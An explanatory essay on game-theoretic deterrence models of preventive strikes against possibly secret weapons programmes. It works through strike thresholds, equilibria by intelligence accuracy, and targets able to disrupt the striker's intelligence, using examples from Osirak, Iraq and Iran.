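# Preemptive Strikes under Incomplete Information: Deterrence Models with Disrupted Intelligence

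## Secret programmes, imperfect intelligence and the decision to strike

A preventive strike is an attack by one state to stop another from gaining a dangerous capability. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building a nuclear weapon, and the United States led the invasion of Iraq in 2003 largely on the argument that Saddam Hussein's government held weapons of mass destruction. Economists and political scientists study such decisions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

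The models have two players, a striker state that may attack and a target state that may be secretly building a weapon the striker fears. By convention in this literature, the striker is "she" and the target is "he". Attacking a real programme removes a danger, but attacking one that does not exist, a mistaken strike, kills people and damages the striker's reputation without removing any danger, as the United States found when no large arsenal turned up in Iraq. The striker cannot be certain which she faces, and if she waits for proof, the weapon may already exist by the time she has it.

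Deterrence is the use of a threat to keep somebody from acting, and a state may threaten to attack because it would rather not have to. Most deterrence theory concerns moves that everybody can see. Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Perfect Deterrence*, trace the theory's classical form to the years after 1945, when Bernard Brodie, Thomas Schelling and others worked out how nuclear weapons had changed the purpose of armies. A state that suffers an invasion or a nuclear attack knows that it has happened, so its difficulty is making the threat of retaliation believable beforehand. A secret weapons programme changes the problem, as Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2023) point out in *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information*. By the time the target's move becomes public, the capability exists, and an attack may then be ruinous or impossible. The striker has to act earlier, on intelligence that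 can be wrong. Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser suspect that leaders and analysts have caused much confusion by applying the theory of public moves to secret ones.

### Preemption, prevention and the failure to bargain

*Striking First*, a 2006 study from the American research institute RAND, distinguishes two kinds of attack that politicians tend to conflate. A state launches a preemptive strike because it believes the enemy is about to attack and that it is better to hit first. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. A state launches a preventive strike against a more distant threat because it would rather fight now than later, usually because the balance of forces is shifting against it. The Israeli strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor and the 2003 invasion of Iraq were both preventive. International law generally accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence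 and usually rejects preventive ones, so governments have a reason to call their attacks preemptive. The American National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for both.

The labels are still muddled. When the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, officials called the strikes preemptive. RFE/RL's *US Says Iran Rejected Nuclear Offer Before Preemptive Strikes* reports that they justified the strikes by citing both a missile attack that Iran might soon launch and its long-term nuclear ambitions. The first justification came into dispute within days. Inquisitr's *Pentagon Reveals Shocking Information Regarding Trump's Attack On Iran* (2026) relays an account from CNN's sources, who said that Pentagon briefers had told congressional staff that Iran was not planning to strike American forces unless Israel attacked first.

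Models of secret programmes are models of prevention, whatever they are called, but they simplify it. *Striking First* observes that poor intelligence is the main source of doubt when a threat is imminent, while over longer periods the future itself is uncertain, because nobody knows what a rival will do with a weapon in ten years' time. The models treat only the programme's existence as uncertain, and they combine everything that might follow from it into a single number for the harm of leaving the programme standing.

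Both kinds of attack raise a puzzle that Fearon (1995) set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Both sides suffer losses in a war, so there ought to be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and each would suffer losses worth 0.1 whoever won. The first state then expects 0.5 from fighting and the second expects 0.3, so any division that gives the first between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war.

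Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might still miss such a division. The first is that states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. In 1904 Japan's leaders knew much more about the strength of their forces than Russia's leaders did, but the Russians had no reason to believe them if they simply said so, and explaining how Japan meant to win might have spoilt the plan. The second is a commitment problem, which arises because no authority above states can hold them to a bargain that one of them will later want to break.

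Preventive war, in Fearon's analysis, comes from commitment. Let p1 be the rising state's chance of winning a war today and p2 its chance from the next period on. Let c be the declining state's cost of war, and δ, between 0 and 1, the weight that both give to the next period relative to this one. The declining state attacks now if

δ·p2 − p1 > c·(1 − δ)².

With p1 = 0.3, p2 = 0.7, δ = 0.9 and losses from war equal to one whole period's stakes, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.01. The rising state would promise to limit its later demands to avoid the attack, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion.

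Fearon treats preemption, too, as a commitment problem, in which the advantage of shooting first is so large that neither side can trust the other to hold its fire. Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack is the best-known version of this problem. Fearon doubts that this problem alone has caused wars, even in 1914. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, operates in both cases.

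A secret weapons programme combines the commitment problem with the information problem. In Fearon's example the shift in power is exogenous, whereas a government chooses whether to start a weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro (2014) show in *Known Unknowns* that if the striker could observe that choice perfectly, her threat of preventive war would deter the programme and there would be peace. If she cannot, the target may build in the hope of finishing a weapon before she finds out, and because she knows this, she may strike without conclusive evidence. The target's denials are little help to her, because he would deny building a weapon either way.

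### The payoffs and the strike threshold

Ma and his colleagues model one secret choice and one response, using the same payoffs as Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*. The target first chooses in secret whether to build. The striker then receives an intelligence signal, either an alarm or an all-clear, and decides whether to strike. The signal accuracy, α, is the probability that the signal is correct, and it lies between 1/2 (a coin toss) and 1. A payoff measures how much a player likes an outcome, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Each cell gives the target's payoff first and the striker's second.

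| | Striker holds back | Striker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Target does not build** | w1, 1 | r1, r2 |
| **Target builds** | 1, 0 | 0, w2 |

The payoffs satisfy 0 < r < w < 1 for each player. The target's best outcome is to build the weapon without being attacked, and its worst is to build it and lose everything in an attack. The striker's best outcome is that the target does not build and she does not strike. Her next best is a justified strike (w2), followed by a mistaken one (r2), and her worst is a rival with the weapon (0).

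That last preference, to bomb a country that has no weapon rather than leave a rival with one, is debatable. Jelnov and colleagues have limited raids in mind, and mention that the attack on Osirak killed 11 people. The ranking is much less obvious for an invasion and occupation. In the table, an attack also always destroys the capability, and no retaliation or rebuilding follows. After Osirak, Iraq made its programme much harder to hit, which suggests that a real striker gains less than w2 implies.

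The striker does not see the target's move, which game theorists call imperfect information. She may also not know his type, meaning some fixed fact about him, and the game is then one of incomplete information. For Jelnov and colleagues, the type is how much the target would lose by opening his facilities to inspectors, and for Ma and colleagues, it is whether he has the means to disrupt her intelligence. In both models, she assigns a probability to each possible type.

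Her decision itself takes one line of algebra. Let q be the probability, in her judgement, that the target is building. If she attacks, she expects q·w2 + (1 − q)·r2. If she holds back, she expects 1 − q, since she gets 1 when there is no programme and 0 when there is. Attacking is at least as good when

q ≥ (1 − r2) / (1 − r2 + w2).

The right-hand side is the strike threshold. It depends on 1 − r2, her loss from attacking a target who was not building, and w2, her loss from sparing one who was. In an example from Ma and colleagues, r2 = 0.5 and w2 = 0.75, so the threshold is 0.5/1.25, or 0.4. This striker can attack even when she thinks there is probably no programme. Jelnov and colleagues give an example with r2 = 0.2 and w2 = 0.7, which puts the threshold at about 0.53. The formula still applies if the disputed ranking changes. If a mistaken strike were far worse than a rival with the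 weapon, say r2 = −1 with w2 still 0.75, the threshold would rise to about 0.73.

### From an alarm to a probability, and why that is not enough

The striker uses Bayes' rule to turn an alarm into a probability she can compare with her threshold. She starts from a prior, the probability she gave to a programme before the signal came. Suppose the prior is 0.2 and the accuracy of her intelligence is 0.8, and imagine 100 states in the target's position. Twenty are building, and her intelligence raises the alarm over 16 of them. Eighty are not, and it raises a false alarm over 16 of those. Half of the 32 alarms are therefore real, so an alarm lifts her belief from 0.2 to 0.5. This is above the threshold of 0.4, and she attacks. After an all-clear, her belief drops to about 0.06 and she holds back.

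The answer is sensitive to the striker's prior. If she had started at 10 per cent, the same alarm from the same intelligence service would have raised her estimate only to about 31 per cent, and she would not have struck. It therefore matters where the prior comes from. A doctor testing for a disease can take it from medical records, because the disease does not respond to the doctor's plans. But the striker's prior is about whether the target builds, and his decision depends on what he expects her to do.

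Ma and colleagues give the core of the argument in a footnote. If the target knows that the striker will never attack, he builds, and she would do better to attack. If he knows that she will always attack, he does not build, since he prefers r1 to 0, and she would do better to hold back. Neither policy can therefore be part of an equilibrium. Always following the signal also fails, at least when the target cannot disrupt it. If the signal is good enough to keep him from building, every alarm is false and she should ignore it. If it is not good enough, he builds for certain and she should attack even on an all-clear.

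The remaining possibility is that the players keep each other guessing by using mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each possible action. Governments do not make such decisions at random, so the probabilities are better understood as each side's uncertainty about what the other will do. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which each player does as well as possible given the beliefs and the other's strategy, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The striker's prior is therefore determined as part of the equilibrium rather than known beforehand.

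Mistaken strikes weaken a threat's deterrent effect because they make restraint less safe. If the target builds, his expected payoff is 1 minus the chance of an attack. If he does not build, it is w1 minus (w1 − r1) times the chance that he is attacked anyway. With w1 = 0.625 and r1 = 0.125, again from Ma and colleagues' example, a 37.5 per cent chance of attack if he builds is enough to deter him, provided the striker never attacks when he has not built. If she attacks one time in five when he has not built, the required chance rises to 47.5 per cent.

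With no intelligence, the striker cannot treat a target who is building differently from one who is not. Jelnov and colleagues solve this case, and for a target who never opens his facilities to inspectors, their formula gives an attack probability of (1 − w1)/(1 − w1 + r1), which is 0.75 with these numbers. The target builds with probability 0.4, the striker's threshold for attacking. At that probability she is indifferent between attacking and holding back, while at any other she would strictly prefer one of them. The most common result, 45 per cent of the time, is an attack on a target who was not building. The striker's expected payoff is 0.6 and the target's is 0.25. Mutual restraint would have given them 1 and 0.625, but neither can count on it, which makes this a simple case of Fearon's puzzle.

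With intelligence of 0.8 accuracy, the target now builds with probability one in seven. At that prior, an alarm raises the striker's belief to exactly the threshold of 0.4. Jelnov and colleagues find that above a critical level of accuracy, an alarm raises her belief only to the threshold, however accurate her intelligence becomes, because a target who expects detection builds less often, so a larger share of alarms are false.

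## How the accuracy of intelligence changes the probability of a strike

The critical level of accuracy comes from one comparison. Suppose the striker simply follows her intelligence, attacking after every alarm and never after an all-clear. A target who builds then escapes only when the signal is wrong, so his expected payoff is 1 − α. A target who does not build gets w1 when the signal is right and r1 when it is wrong, which averages α·w1 + (1 − α)·r1. The two are equal when

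α = (1 − r1) / (1 − r1 + w1).

This value is the dividing accuracy. If the striker followed intelligence more accurate than this, the target would never build, but if the intelligence were less accurate, the target would always build.

Jelnov and colleagues find one kind of equilibrium on each side of this value. In the cautious equilibrium above it, the striker never attacks after an all-clear and only sometimes attacks after an alarm. In the aggressive equilibrium below it, she always attacks after an alarm and sometimes attacks even after an all-clear. In their full model, the target can also open his facilities to inspectors, but the results below apply to a target who keeps them closed.

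### Deriving the two equilibria

The striker's estimate is higher after an alarm than after an all-clear. She is willing to randomize only if her estimate equals her strike threshold, so she can do so after one of the signals but not both. If she randomizes after an alarm, an all-clear puts her below the threshold and she holds back. If she randomizes after an all-clear, an alarm puts her above the threshold and she attacks. Always attacking after an alarm and always holding back after an all-clear is an equilibrium only at the dividing accuracy.

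The target must be indifferent as well, or he would make one choice for certain and she would respond to it. Building gives him 1 minus the chance of a strike on a builder. Not building gives him w1, minus (w1 − r1) times the chance of a mistaken strike. These must be equal, and that condition fixes how often the striker attacks. In the cautious equilibrium, let a be the probability that she attacks after an alarm. A builder sets off an alarm with probability α and an innocent target, one who is not building, does so with probability 1 − α. The condition is therefore

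1 − α·a = w1 − (w1 − r1)·(1 − α)·a,

which gives

a = (1 − w1) / (α − (1 − α)(w1 − r1)).

This probability falls as accuracy rises, and it is below 1 only above the dividing accuracy. In the aggressive equilibrium she attacks after every alarm and also, with probability n, after an all-clear. The target's indifference now gives

n = 1 − r1 / (1 − α(1 + w1 − r1)).

This falls with accuracy too, and it reaches zero at the dividing accuracy.

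The striker's own indifference fixes x, the probability that the target builds. At her threshold, the odds that a programme exists are (1 − r2) to w2. An alarm multiplies her prior odds by α/(1 − α), and an all-clear divides them by the same number. The result has to equal the threshold odds after an alarm in the cautious equilibrium, and after an all-clear in the aggressive one. Hence

cautious: x = (1 − r2)(1 − α) / (w2·α + (1 − r2)(1 − α))

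aggressive: x = (1 − r2)·α / (w2·(1 − α) + (1 − r2)·α).

The aggressive equilibrium exists only if 1 − w1 is greater than r1. The reason is clearest when the intelligence is no better than a coin toss. A striker who follows it then attacks half the time, whatever the target does. Building leaves the target better off by 1 − w1 if no strike comes and worse off by r1 if one does, so at even odds he builds if 1 − w1 is larger. To deter him, the striker has to attack more than half the time, which means sometimes attacking after an all-clear. If r1 is larger, an even chance of attack already deters him, and better intelligence strengthens the deterrent by making an attack more likely if he builds than if he doesn't. She then never needs to attack after an all-clear, and the dividing accuracy given by the formula is below 1/2, outside the range of α.

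The width of the aggressive range depends on how badly the target wants the weapon. With Ma and colleagues' values of w1 = 0.625 and r1 = 0.125, the dividing accuracy is 0.58, so intelligence only slightly better than chance is enough for the cautious equilibrium. For a target who cares about almost nothing except the weapon, w1 is close to zero and the dividing accuracy is close to 1, so even very good intelligence leaves the striker in the aggressive equilibrium.

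### A target who badly wants the weapon

Jelnov and colleagues use a target of this kind in their numerical example, with w1 = 0.15 and r1 = 0.1. Their striker has r2 = 0.2 and w2 = 0.7, which makes her threshold about 0.53. They print a dividing accuracy of 0.818, but their formula gives 0.9/1.05, or 0.857. The printed figure would be right if w1 were 0.2. The error doesn't affect the case they discuss, an accuracy of 0.8, which is below both figures.

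Even when the signal is right four times out of five, the target builds with probability 0.82. The striker attacks after every alarm and after 37.5 per cent of all-clears. It therefore attacks an innocent target with probability 0.5, which is the sum of 0.2 from false alarms and 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3 from correct all-clears.

A striker who attacks after an all-clear is still interpreting the signal correctly. In 1,000 such confrontations, the target is building in about 821, and the intelligence misses 164 of these programmes. He is not building in the other 179, and the intelligence correctly clears him in 144. Of the 308 all-clears, 53 per cent are therefore wrong, which is exactly her threshold for attacking.

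Jelnov and colleagues call the outcome tragic when the signal correctly reports that the target has not built and the striker attacks anyway. This happens in about 54 of the 1,000 confrontations, and the number is small only because so few of these targets have refrained from building.

The formulas give the following results for the same two players at four levels of accuracy.

| | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
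|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | aggressive | aggressive | cautious | cautious |
| Target builds | 63% | 82% | 11% | 1.1% |
| Strike after an alarm | 100% | 100% | 95% | 86% |
| Strike after an all-clear | 73% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Strike if the target is building | 89% | 87.5% | 85% | 85% |
| Strike if he is not building | 84% | 50% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| Strike, all cases | 87% | 81% | 18% | 1.8% |
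| Target's payoff | 0.108 | 0.125 | 0.145 | 0.150 |
| Striker's payoff | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

(For an accuracy of 0.8, Jelnov and colleagues give an overall strike probability of 0.73 instead of 0.81, because one target in ten in their example opens his facilities and avoids attack. Their printed formula for mistaken strikes in the cautious equilibrium also contains a stray term. The 9.5 per cent comes from the indifference condition.)

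The main result is in the row for all cases. A striker with poor intelligence attacks most of the time, and one with excellent intelligence hardly ever does. The probability that she attacks a target who is really building barely changes, because it has to stay high enough to make him hesitate. With poor intelligence, she can keep it that high only by attacking after all-clears too, since builders are so often cleared. These attacks also hit innocent targets. As accuracy improves, she can threaten builders just as much while attacking innocent targets less often.

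Most of the fall in strikes happens at the dividing accuracy of 0.857. Just below it, the target builds 87 per cent of the time and the striker attacks 77 per cent of the time. Just above it, he builds 16 per cent of the time and she attacks 26 per cent of the time. The jump is in how often the target builds. The striker's strategy changes smoothly, since on both sides of the line she attacks after nearly every alarm and almost never after an all-clear. *There may not be weapons of mass destruction. Should we still attack?*, Mapping Ignorance's plain-language account of the model, instead attributes the jump to a change in her strategy. No government could measure the accuracy of its spies finely enough to tell 0.85 from 0.87, so the sudden drop deserves less trust than the general downward trend.

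Throughout the aggressive range, however, more accurate intelligence makes the target more likely to build. This follows from Jelnov and colleagues' formula for x, and they acknowledge it later in the paper, although their introduction claims that less reliable intelligence never makes building less likely. In the example, the target builds 63 per cent of the time at an accuracy of 0.6 and 82 per cent at 0.8. An all-clear is more reassuring when intelligence is more accurate, so the striker can be undecided after one only if building is more common to begin with. A modest improvement in poor intelligence may therefore lead to more secret programmes, even though it reduces strikes.

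More accurate intelligence makes each innocent target safer, but it does not steadily reduce the number of mistaken strikes. When accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.9, mistaken strikes fall only from about 9.0 to 8.4 per cent of all confrontations. Each innocent target is much safer, but there are about five times as many of them. Justified strikes fall from 72 to 10 per cent of confrontations because far fewer targets have a programme to attack.

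### Why both sides gain from better intelligence

It is easy to see why the striker would want better intelligence. That her target should want her to have it is more surprising, and it follows from his indifference. Since building and not building are worth the same to him, his expected payoff is whatever he would get by never building:

w1 − (w1 − r1) × (chance of a mistaken strike).

More accurate intelligence lowers the chance that an innocent target is struck, so his payoff rises. The gain is small in the example above, from 0.105 with no intelligence to at most 0.15, because this target cares very little about anything except the weapon. The gain is much larger with the numbers from Ma and colleagues, where intelligence with an accuracy of 0.8 raises the target's payoff from 0.25 to 0.57 and the striker's from 0.60 to 0.86.

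The striker gains from accurate intelligence indirectly. In the cautious equilibrium, she is indifferent between attacking and holding back after an alarm, so on average she does no better than if she never attacked. Her payoff is 1 − x, the probability that no programme exists. Accuracy raises this payoff because the target builds less often when he knows her intelligence is accurate. In the aggressive equilibrium, she does no better than if she always attacked, but she still gains from accuracy because a larger share of her attacks hit real programmes.

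These results depend on the target knowing how accurate the striker's intelligence is. A target that does not know the striker has acquired a better source cannot respond by building less. This is a serious qualification, because intelligence services work hard to hide what they can and cannot see. *Attacking a nuclear facility* (Ma and Biran, 2023) studies the same two countries but makes the accuracy of the intelligence the striker's private information. The target then does not necessarily gain when accuracy improves.

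### Why the striker doubts an accurate alarm

In the cautious equilibrium the striker ignores some alarms, and she ignores more of them as her intelligence improves. With an accuracy of 0.9, about 113 of the targets in 1,000 confrontations are building, and 101 of these set off an alarm. The other 887 are innocent and set off 89 false alarms, so 53 per cent of alarms are real. With an accuracy of 0.99, programmes are so rare that it takes 10,000 confrontations to find a similar number of builders. The 114 builders set off 113 alarms and the 9,886 innocent targets set off 99, so the share of real alarms is again 53 per cent.

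Each improvement in detection reduces both false alarms and real programmes, and the two effects cancel out exactly.

As accuracy approaches 1, the share of alarms that the striker ignores approaches w1. This limit is 15 per cent in the example from Jelnov and colleagues. With the numbers from Ma and colleagues it is 62.5 per cent, so a striker with almost perfect intelligence would ignore most of her alarms. If her intelligence were perfect, the threat of a strike would deter the target from ever building, and she would never have to carry it out.

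Jelnov and colleagues credit a result similar to one of theirs to two earlier models of arms-control verification, one in Wittman (1989) and the other in O'Neill's *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991).

This is the least convincing part of the model as a description of how governments behave. The striker's doubt is justified only if the target judges the accuracy of her intelligence correctly and builds as rarely as he would in equilibrium. Suppose the target believes that her accuracy is 0.8 when it is 0.99. In the example, he would build 82 per cent of the time, so almost every alarm would be real and ignoring one would be foolish. A striker who suspects that her rival is overconfident about his secrecy therefore has good reason to take an alarm more seriously than she would in equilibrium.

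### The size of the threat and the cost of war

The model assumes that the striker would rather attack than face a rival with the weapon. Debs and Monteiro examine when that is so. In their model, the target decides whether to invest in a capability that would shift the balance of power. The investment takes effect after a delay, during which the striker can fight a preventive war. Whether she is willing to fight depends on how far the balance would shift and how much she would lose in the war.

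In a simplified version of her decision, let s be her loss if the programme succeeds and c her loss from a war, and assume that a war always stops the programme. If she attacks, she loses c whether or not there was a programme. If she holds back, she loses s with probability q, the probability that a programme exists. Attacking is at least as good when q·s ≥ c, so her strike threshold is c/s. If s is 10 and c is 3, she attacks once she puts the probability of a programme at 30 per cent. If c is 8, she needs 80 per cent. If c is 12, no evidence could make her attack, so the target can build in the open and the balance of power shifts without a war. If a war would stop the programme only with probability e, the threshold becomes c/(e·s), which is twice as high when a war succeeds half the time.

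The political scientist David Lake summarises the model's predictions in a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva. Preventive war becomes more likely when it brings smaller losses, when it is more effective and when the striker is less certain about the programme. The same three changes make the war more likely to be a mistake.

In both models, perfect detection brings peace. When detection is imperfect, a rational striker sometimes attacks a target that is not building weapons, and she is more likely to attack when her information is worse. Jelnov and colleagues had limited raids in mind, while Debs and Monteiro were thinking of the invasion of Iraq, so these conclusions do not seem to depend on the scale of the attack. They hold only if the striker would rather fight than let the programme succeed.

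The models differ over what happens when attacking does less harm to the striker. In the equations from Jelnov and colleagues, her attack probabilities depend only on the target's payoffs, and her own payoffs affect only how often he builds. In the example with an accuracy of 0.9, raising r2 from 0.2 to 0.6 makes a mistaken strike less damaging to her. She attacks after an alarm exactly as often as before, but the target builds in 6 per cent of cases instead of 11, because she now needs a lower probability that he has built to justify an attack. Strikes fall from 18 per cent of cases to 14. In Lake's summary of Debs and Monteiro, by contrast, war becomes more likely as the losses from it fall. Both models imply that a larger share of strikes will be mistaken, and in this example the share rises from 47 per cent to 64 per cent.

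This feature of mixed strategies is strange, because a government that had stopped worrying about mistakes would presumably be quicker to attack. The result holds only if the target notices the change and adjusts. If he keeps building at the old rate, an alarm now puts the striker's estimate well above her lower threshold, so she attacks after every alarm.

Strikes after an all-clear depend more on the particular payoffs. They require that 1 − w1 exceed r1 for the target and that accuracy be below the dividing value. The model also requires r1 to be positive, meaning that a target who will be attacked anyway would rather be innocent. Mapping Ignorance suggests he might prefer this because the attack would vindicate him, but a ruler who expects an attack to end his rule either way may see little benefit in vindication. Jelnov and colleagues contrast their game with Kirstein's 2014 model of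 doping in sport, which has several equilibria and in which an athlete's worst outcome is to be clean and punished anyway. If r1 were negative here, war could become self-fulfilling. A target who expected an attack whatever he did would prefer to build, and the striker would then be right to attack.

Both models also assume that the striker is uncertain and updates her beliefs correctly. Lake questions this for the Iraq war. He argues that everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, and that the administration failed to account for the cost of governing the country afterwards. In terms of the strike threshold, the administration's estimate of q was close to 1 whatever the signal, and its estimate of c was too low. Such a striker attacks whether the signal is an alarm or an all-clear, and better intelligence restrains her only if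 she is willing to believe it.

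## What happens when the target may be able to disrupt the intelligence

So far the target has had no influence over the accuracy of the striker's intelligence. In Ma and colleagues' model, some targets, called disrupters, have a technology that makes an alarm and an all-clear equally likely, whatever the target is doing. Targets without it are called ordinary. The target knows his own type, but the striker knows only the probability that he is a disrupter, which is her disruption belief, β. When she sees an alarm or an all-clear, she cannot tell whether it is a real reading or noise.

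Disruption makes both alarms and all-clears less informative. Suppose the potential attacker's intelligence has an accuracy of 0.9 and, before any signal, she sees a 20 per cent chance that the target is building. If no builder can disrupt the intelligence, an alarm raises her estimate to 69 per cent and an all-clear lowers it to 3 per cent. If every builder disrupts it, an alarm raises her estimate only to 56 per cent and an all-clear lowers it only to 12 per cent.

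### Why a target disrupts only when he builds

At an accuracy of 0.9, an undisrupted signal sets off an alarm nine times out of ten if the target is building and one time in ten if he isn't. Disruption changes both rates to five in ten. So as long as alarms make an attack more likely, a target who can disrupt the signal does so when he builds and leaves it alone when he doesn't.

Ma and colleagues rule out the striker doing the opposite of what her intelligence recommends, attacking after an all-clear and holding back after an alarm, because following the signal always gives her a higher expected payoff. She might also ignore the signal, in which case disruption makes no difference to the target, so his preference is weak in the technical sense that he may be indifferent.

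Only a target that is building weapons has a reason to tamper with the intelligence, so the signal about an innocent target is always intact. This is why accuracy still matters when every target might be a disrupter. The disruption also has to be invisible, because a striker who saw that her signal had been tampered with would know that the target was building. Jamming a satellite or expelling inspectors would not count as disruption in this sense, since the striker can see it happen.

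Ma and colleagues give Saddam Hussein as an example of a leader who disrupted American intelligence. He fits their model poorly because he had no large arsenal, and in the model a target without one wants the striker to have accurate intelligence. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that he wanted Iran and his own army to believe he had the weapons, a motive that neither model includes.

### The five regions

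Two levels of accuracy and two levels of suspicion divide the possible cases. The first level of accuracy, A, is the dividing accuracy from the model without disruption, (1 − r1)/(1 − r1 + w1), which still applies to an ordinary target.

A disrupter is harder to deter. If the striker follows her signal, he escapes half the time when he builds, so his expected payoff from building is 1/2 however good her intelligence is. Not building gives him α·w1 + (1 − α)·r1. The two are equal at his own dividing accuracy,

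A⁺ = (1/2 − r1) / (w1 − r1).

The levels of suspicion come from imagining that every disrupter builds and no ordinary target does. The probability of a programme is then simply β. After an alarm, the odds that there is a programme are β/2 to (1 − β)(1 − α), and after an all-clear they are β/2 to (1 − β)α. Setting each equal to the striker's threshold odds, (1 − r2) to w2, gives

L = 2(1 − α)(1 − r2) / (2(1 − α)(1 − r2) + w2)

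H = 2α(1 − r2) / (2α(1 − r2) + w2).

She follows the signal when β is between L and H. Below L she does not attack even after an alarm, and above H she attacks even after an all-clear.

| Region | Accuracy | Disruption belief | Striker attacks after | Disrupter | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the signal | between A and A⁺ | between L and H | every alarm, no all-clears | always builds | never builds |
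| Cautious, low suspicion | above A | below L | some alarms, no all-clears | always builds | sometimes builds |
| Cautious, high suspicion | above A⁺ | above L | more of the alarms, no all-clears | sometimes builds | never builds |
| Aggressive, low suspicion | below A | below H | every alarm, some all-clears | always builds | sometimes builds |
| Aggressive, high suspicion | below A⁺ | above H | every alarm, more of the all-clears | sometimes builds | never builds |

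When the striker follows the signal, nobody randomizes. Her intelligence deters ordinary targets but not disrupters. Disrupters are common enough that an alarm is worth acting on, but rare enough that she still trusts an all-clear.

When suspicion is low and intelligence is accurate, most alarms would be false if only disrupters built, so the striker would ignore them and ordinary targets would start building. Ordinary targets build just often enough that an alarm raises her suspicion to the threshold for attacking. When suspicion is low and intelligence is inaccurate, following the signal would not deter ordinary targets, so she also has to attack after some all-clears.

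When suspicion is high, the striker has to keep disrupters indifferent between building and not building. If all disrupters built, she would attack so often that building would no longer be worthwhile, so only some of them build. Ordinary targets never build because they are easier to catch.

Within each region, the striker's behaviour does not depend on β at all. With low suspicion she attacks exactly as often as she would if disruption were impossible, because she is still setting her attacks to make an ordinary target indifferent. With high suspicion she sets them for a disrupter, who sets off an alarm only half the time when he builds. Her probability of attacking after an alarm in the cautious region becomes

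a = (1 − w1) / (1/2 − (1 − α)(w1 − r1)),

and her probability of attacking after an all-clear in the aggressive region becomes

n = 1 − r1 / (1/2 − α(w1 − r1)).

The formulas are the same as those without disruption, except that 1/2 replaces the builder's own chance of an alarm or an all-clear. Suspicion therefore changes her behaviour only by moving the model from one region to another. As with the dividing accuracy, the direction of the change matters more than the sudden jump.

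Both aggressive regions, and the region where she follows the signal, disappear when 1 − w1 is less than r1, because an even chance of attack is then enough to deter the target. Take w1 = 0.9 and r1 = 0.3, with intelligence of only 0.55 accuracy and the striker's payoffs from the example below. She never attacks after an all-clear, and she attacks after 36 per cent of alarms when suspicion is low and 43 per cent when it is high. (In discussing this case, Ma and colleagues print α where the boundary between low and high suspicion should have 1 − α. Their proof has it right.)

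### One set of payoffs in all five regions

When r1 = 0.125, w1 = 0.625, r2 = 0.5 and w2 = 0.75, the dividing accuracy is 0.58 for the ordinary target and 0.75 for the disrupter, and the striker's threshold is 0.4. With these values, the formulas from Ma and colleagues give the following results.

| | α = 0.9, β = 0.05 | α = 0.9, β = 0.5 | α = 0.7, β = 0.4 | α = 0.55, β = 0.1 | α = 0.55, β = 0.9 |
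|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | cautious, low suspicion | cautious, high suspicion | following the signal | aggressive, low suspicion | aggressive, high suspicion |
| Disrupter builds | 100% | 24% | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Ordinary target builds | 4.2% | 0% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Building, all targets | 9.0% | 11.8% | 40% | 44.3% | 42.3% |
| Strike after an alarm | 44% | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
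| Strike after an all-clear | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29% | 44% |
| Strike on an innocent target | 4.4% | 8.3% | 30% | 61% | 69% |
| Strike, all cases | 6.7% | 12.3% | 38% | 64% | 71% |
| Disrupter's payoff | 0.779 | 0.583 | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.278 |
| Ordinary target's payoff | 0.603 | 0.583 | 0.475 | 0.321 | 0.278 |
| Striker's payoff | 0.910 | 0.882 | 0.660 | 0.611 | 0.606 |

With accurate intelligence, raising the disruption belief from 5 to 50 per cent nearly doubles the share of alarms that lead to an attack, and so nearly doubles an innocent target's risk of being attacked. Ma and colleagues describe the striker as only slightly more willing to attack in the high-suspicion region, which understates the change in this example. That region also has a low boundary, L, which is 0.118 at an accuracy of 0.9. A striker who thinks there is a one-in-eight chance that her rival can disrupt her intelligence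 therefore behaves like one who thinks the chance is one in two.

With an accuracy of 0.55, she attacks after every alarm at either level of suspicion, so the extra attacks all come after all-clears. Her intelligence then adds little to her payoff, which is 0.606 with a disruption belief of 0.9 and would be 0.600 with no intelligence.

Suspicion of disruption changes the striker's behaviour most when the accuracy of her intelligence is intermediate. With an accuracy of 0.7 and a disruption belief of 0.1, she attacks after 68 per cent of alarms and never after an all-clear. If her belief rises to 0.4, she attacks after every alarm, and at 0.6 she also attacks after 17 per cent of all-clears. The risk that she attacks an innocent target rises from 20 to 30 and then to 42 per cent. A state can therefore go from cautious to aggressive without any decline in its intelligence, because it has more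 reason to think that its rival can interfere with it.

### A target for whom half a chance is enough

A disrupter who builds has an even chance of escaping a striker who follows her signal. Good intelligence can still deter him only if w1, his payoff from being left in peace without the weapon, is above 1/2. In the example, w1 is 0.625, so he can be better off not building. If w1 is 1/2 or less, he prefers to build even when an innocent target would be perfectly safe, and the cautious, high-suspicion region does not exist at any level of accuracy.

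The target in the example from Jelnov and colleagues is of this kind, with w1 = 0.15 and r1 = 0.1, and faces a striker with r2 = 0.2 and w2 = 0.7. With an accuracy of 0.9 and no disruption, the striker attacks in 18 per cent of cases and never after an all-clear. If her disruption belief is 0.8, she attacks after every alarm and after 78 per cent of all-clears. An innocent target's risk of being attacked rises from 9.5 to 80 per cent, the overall probability of a strike to 86 per cent, and the striker's payoff drops from 0.89 to 0.54.

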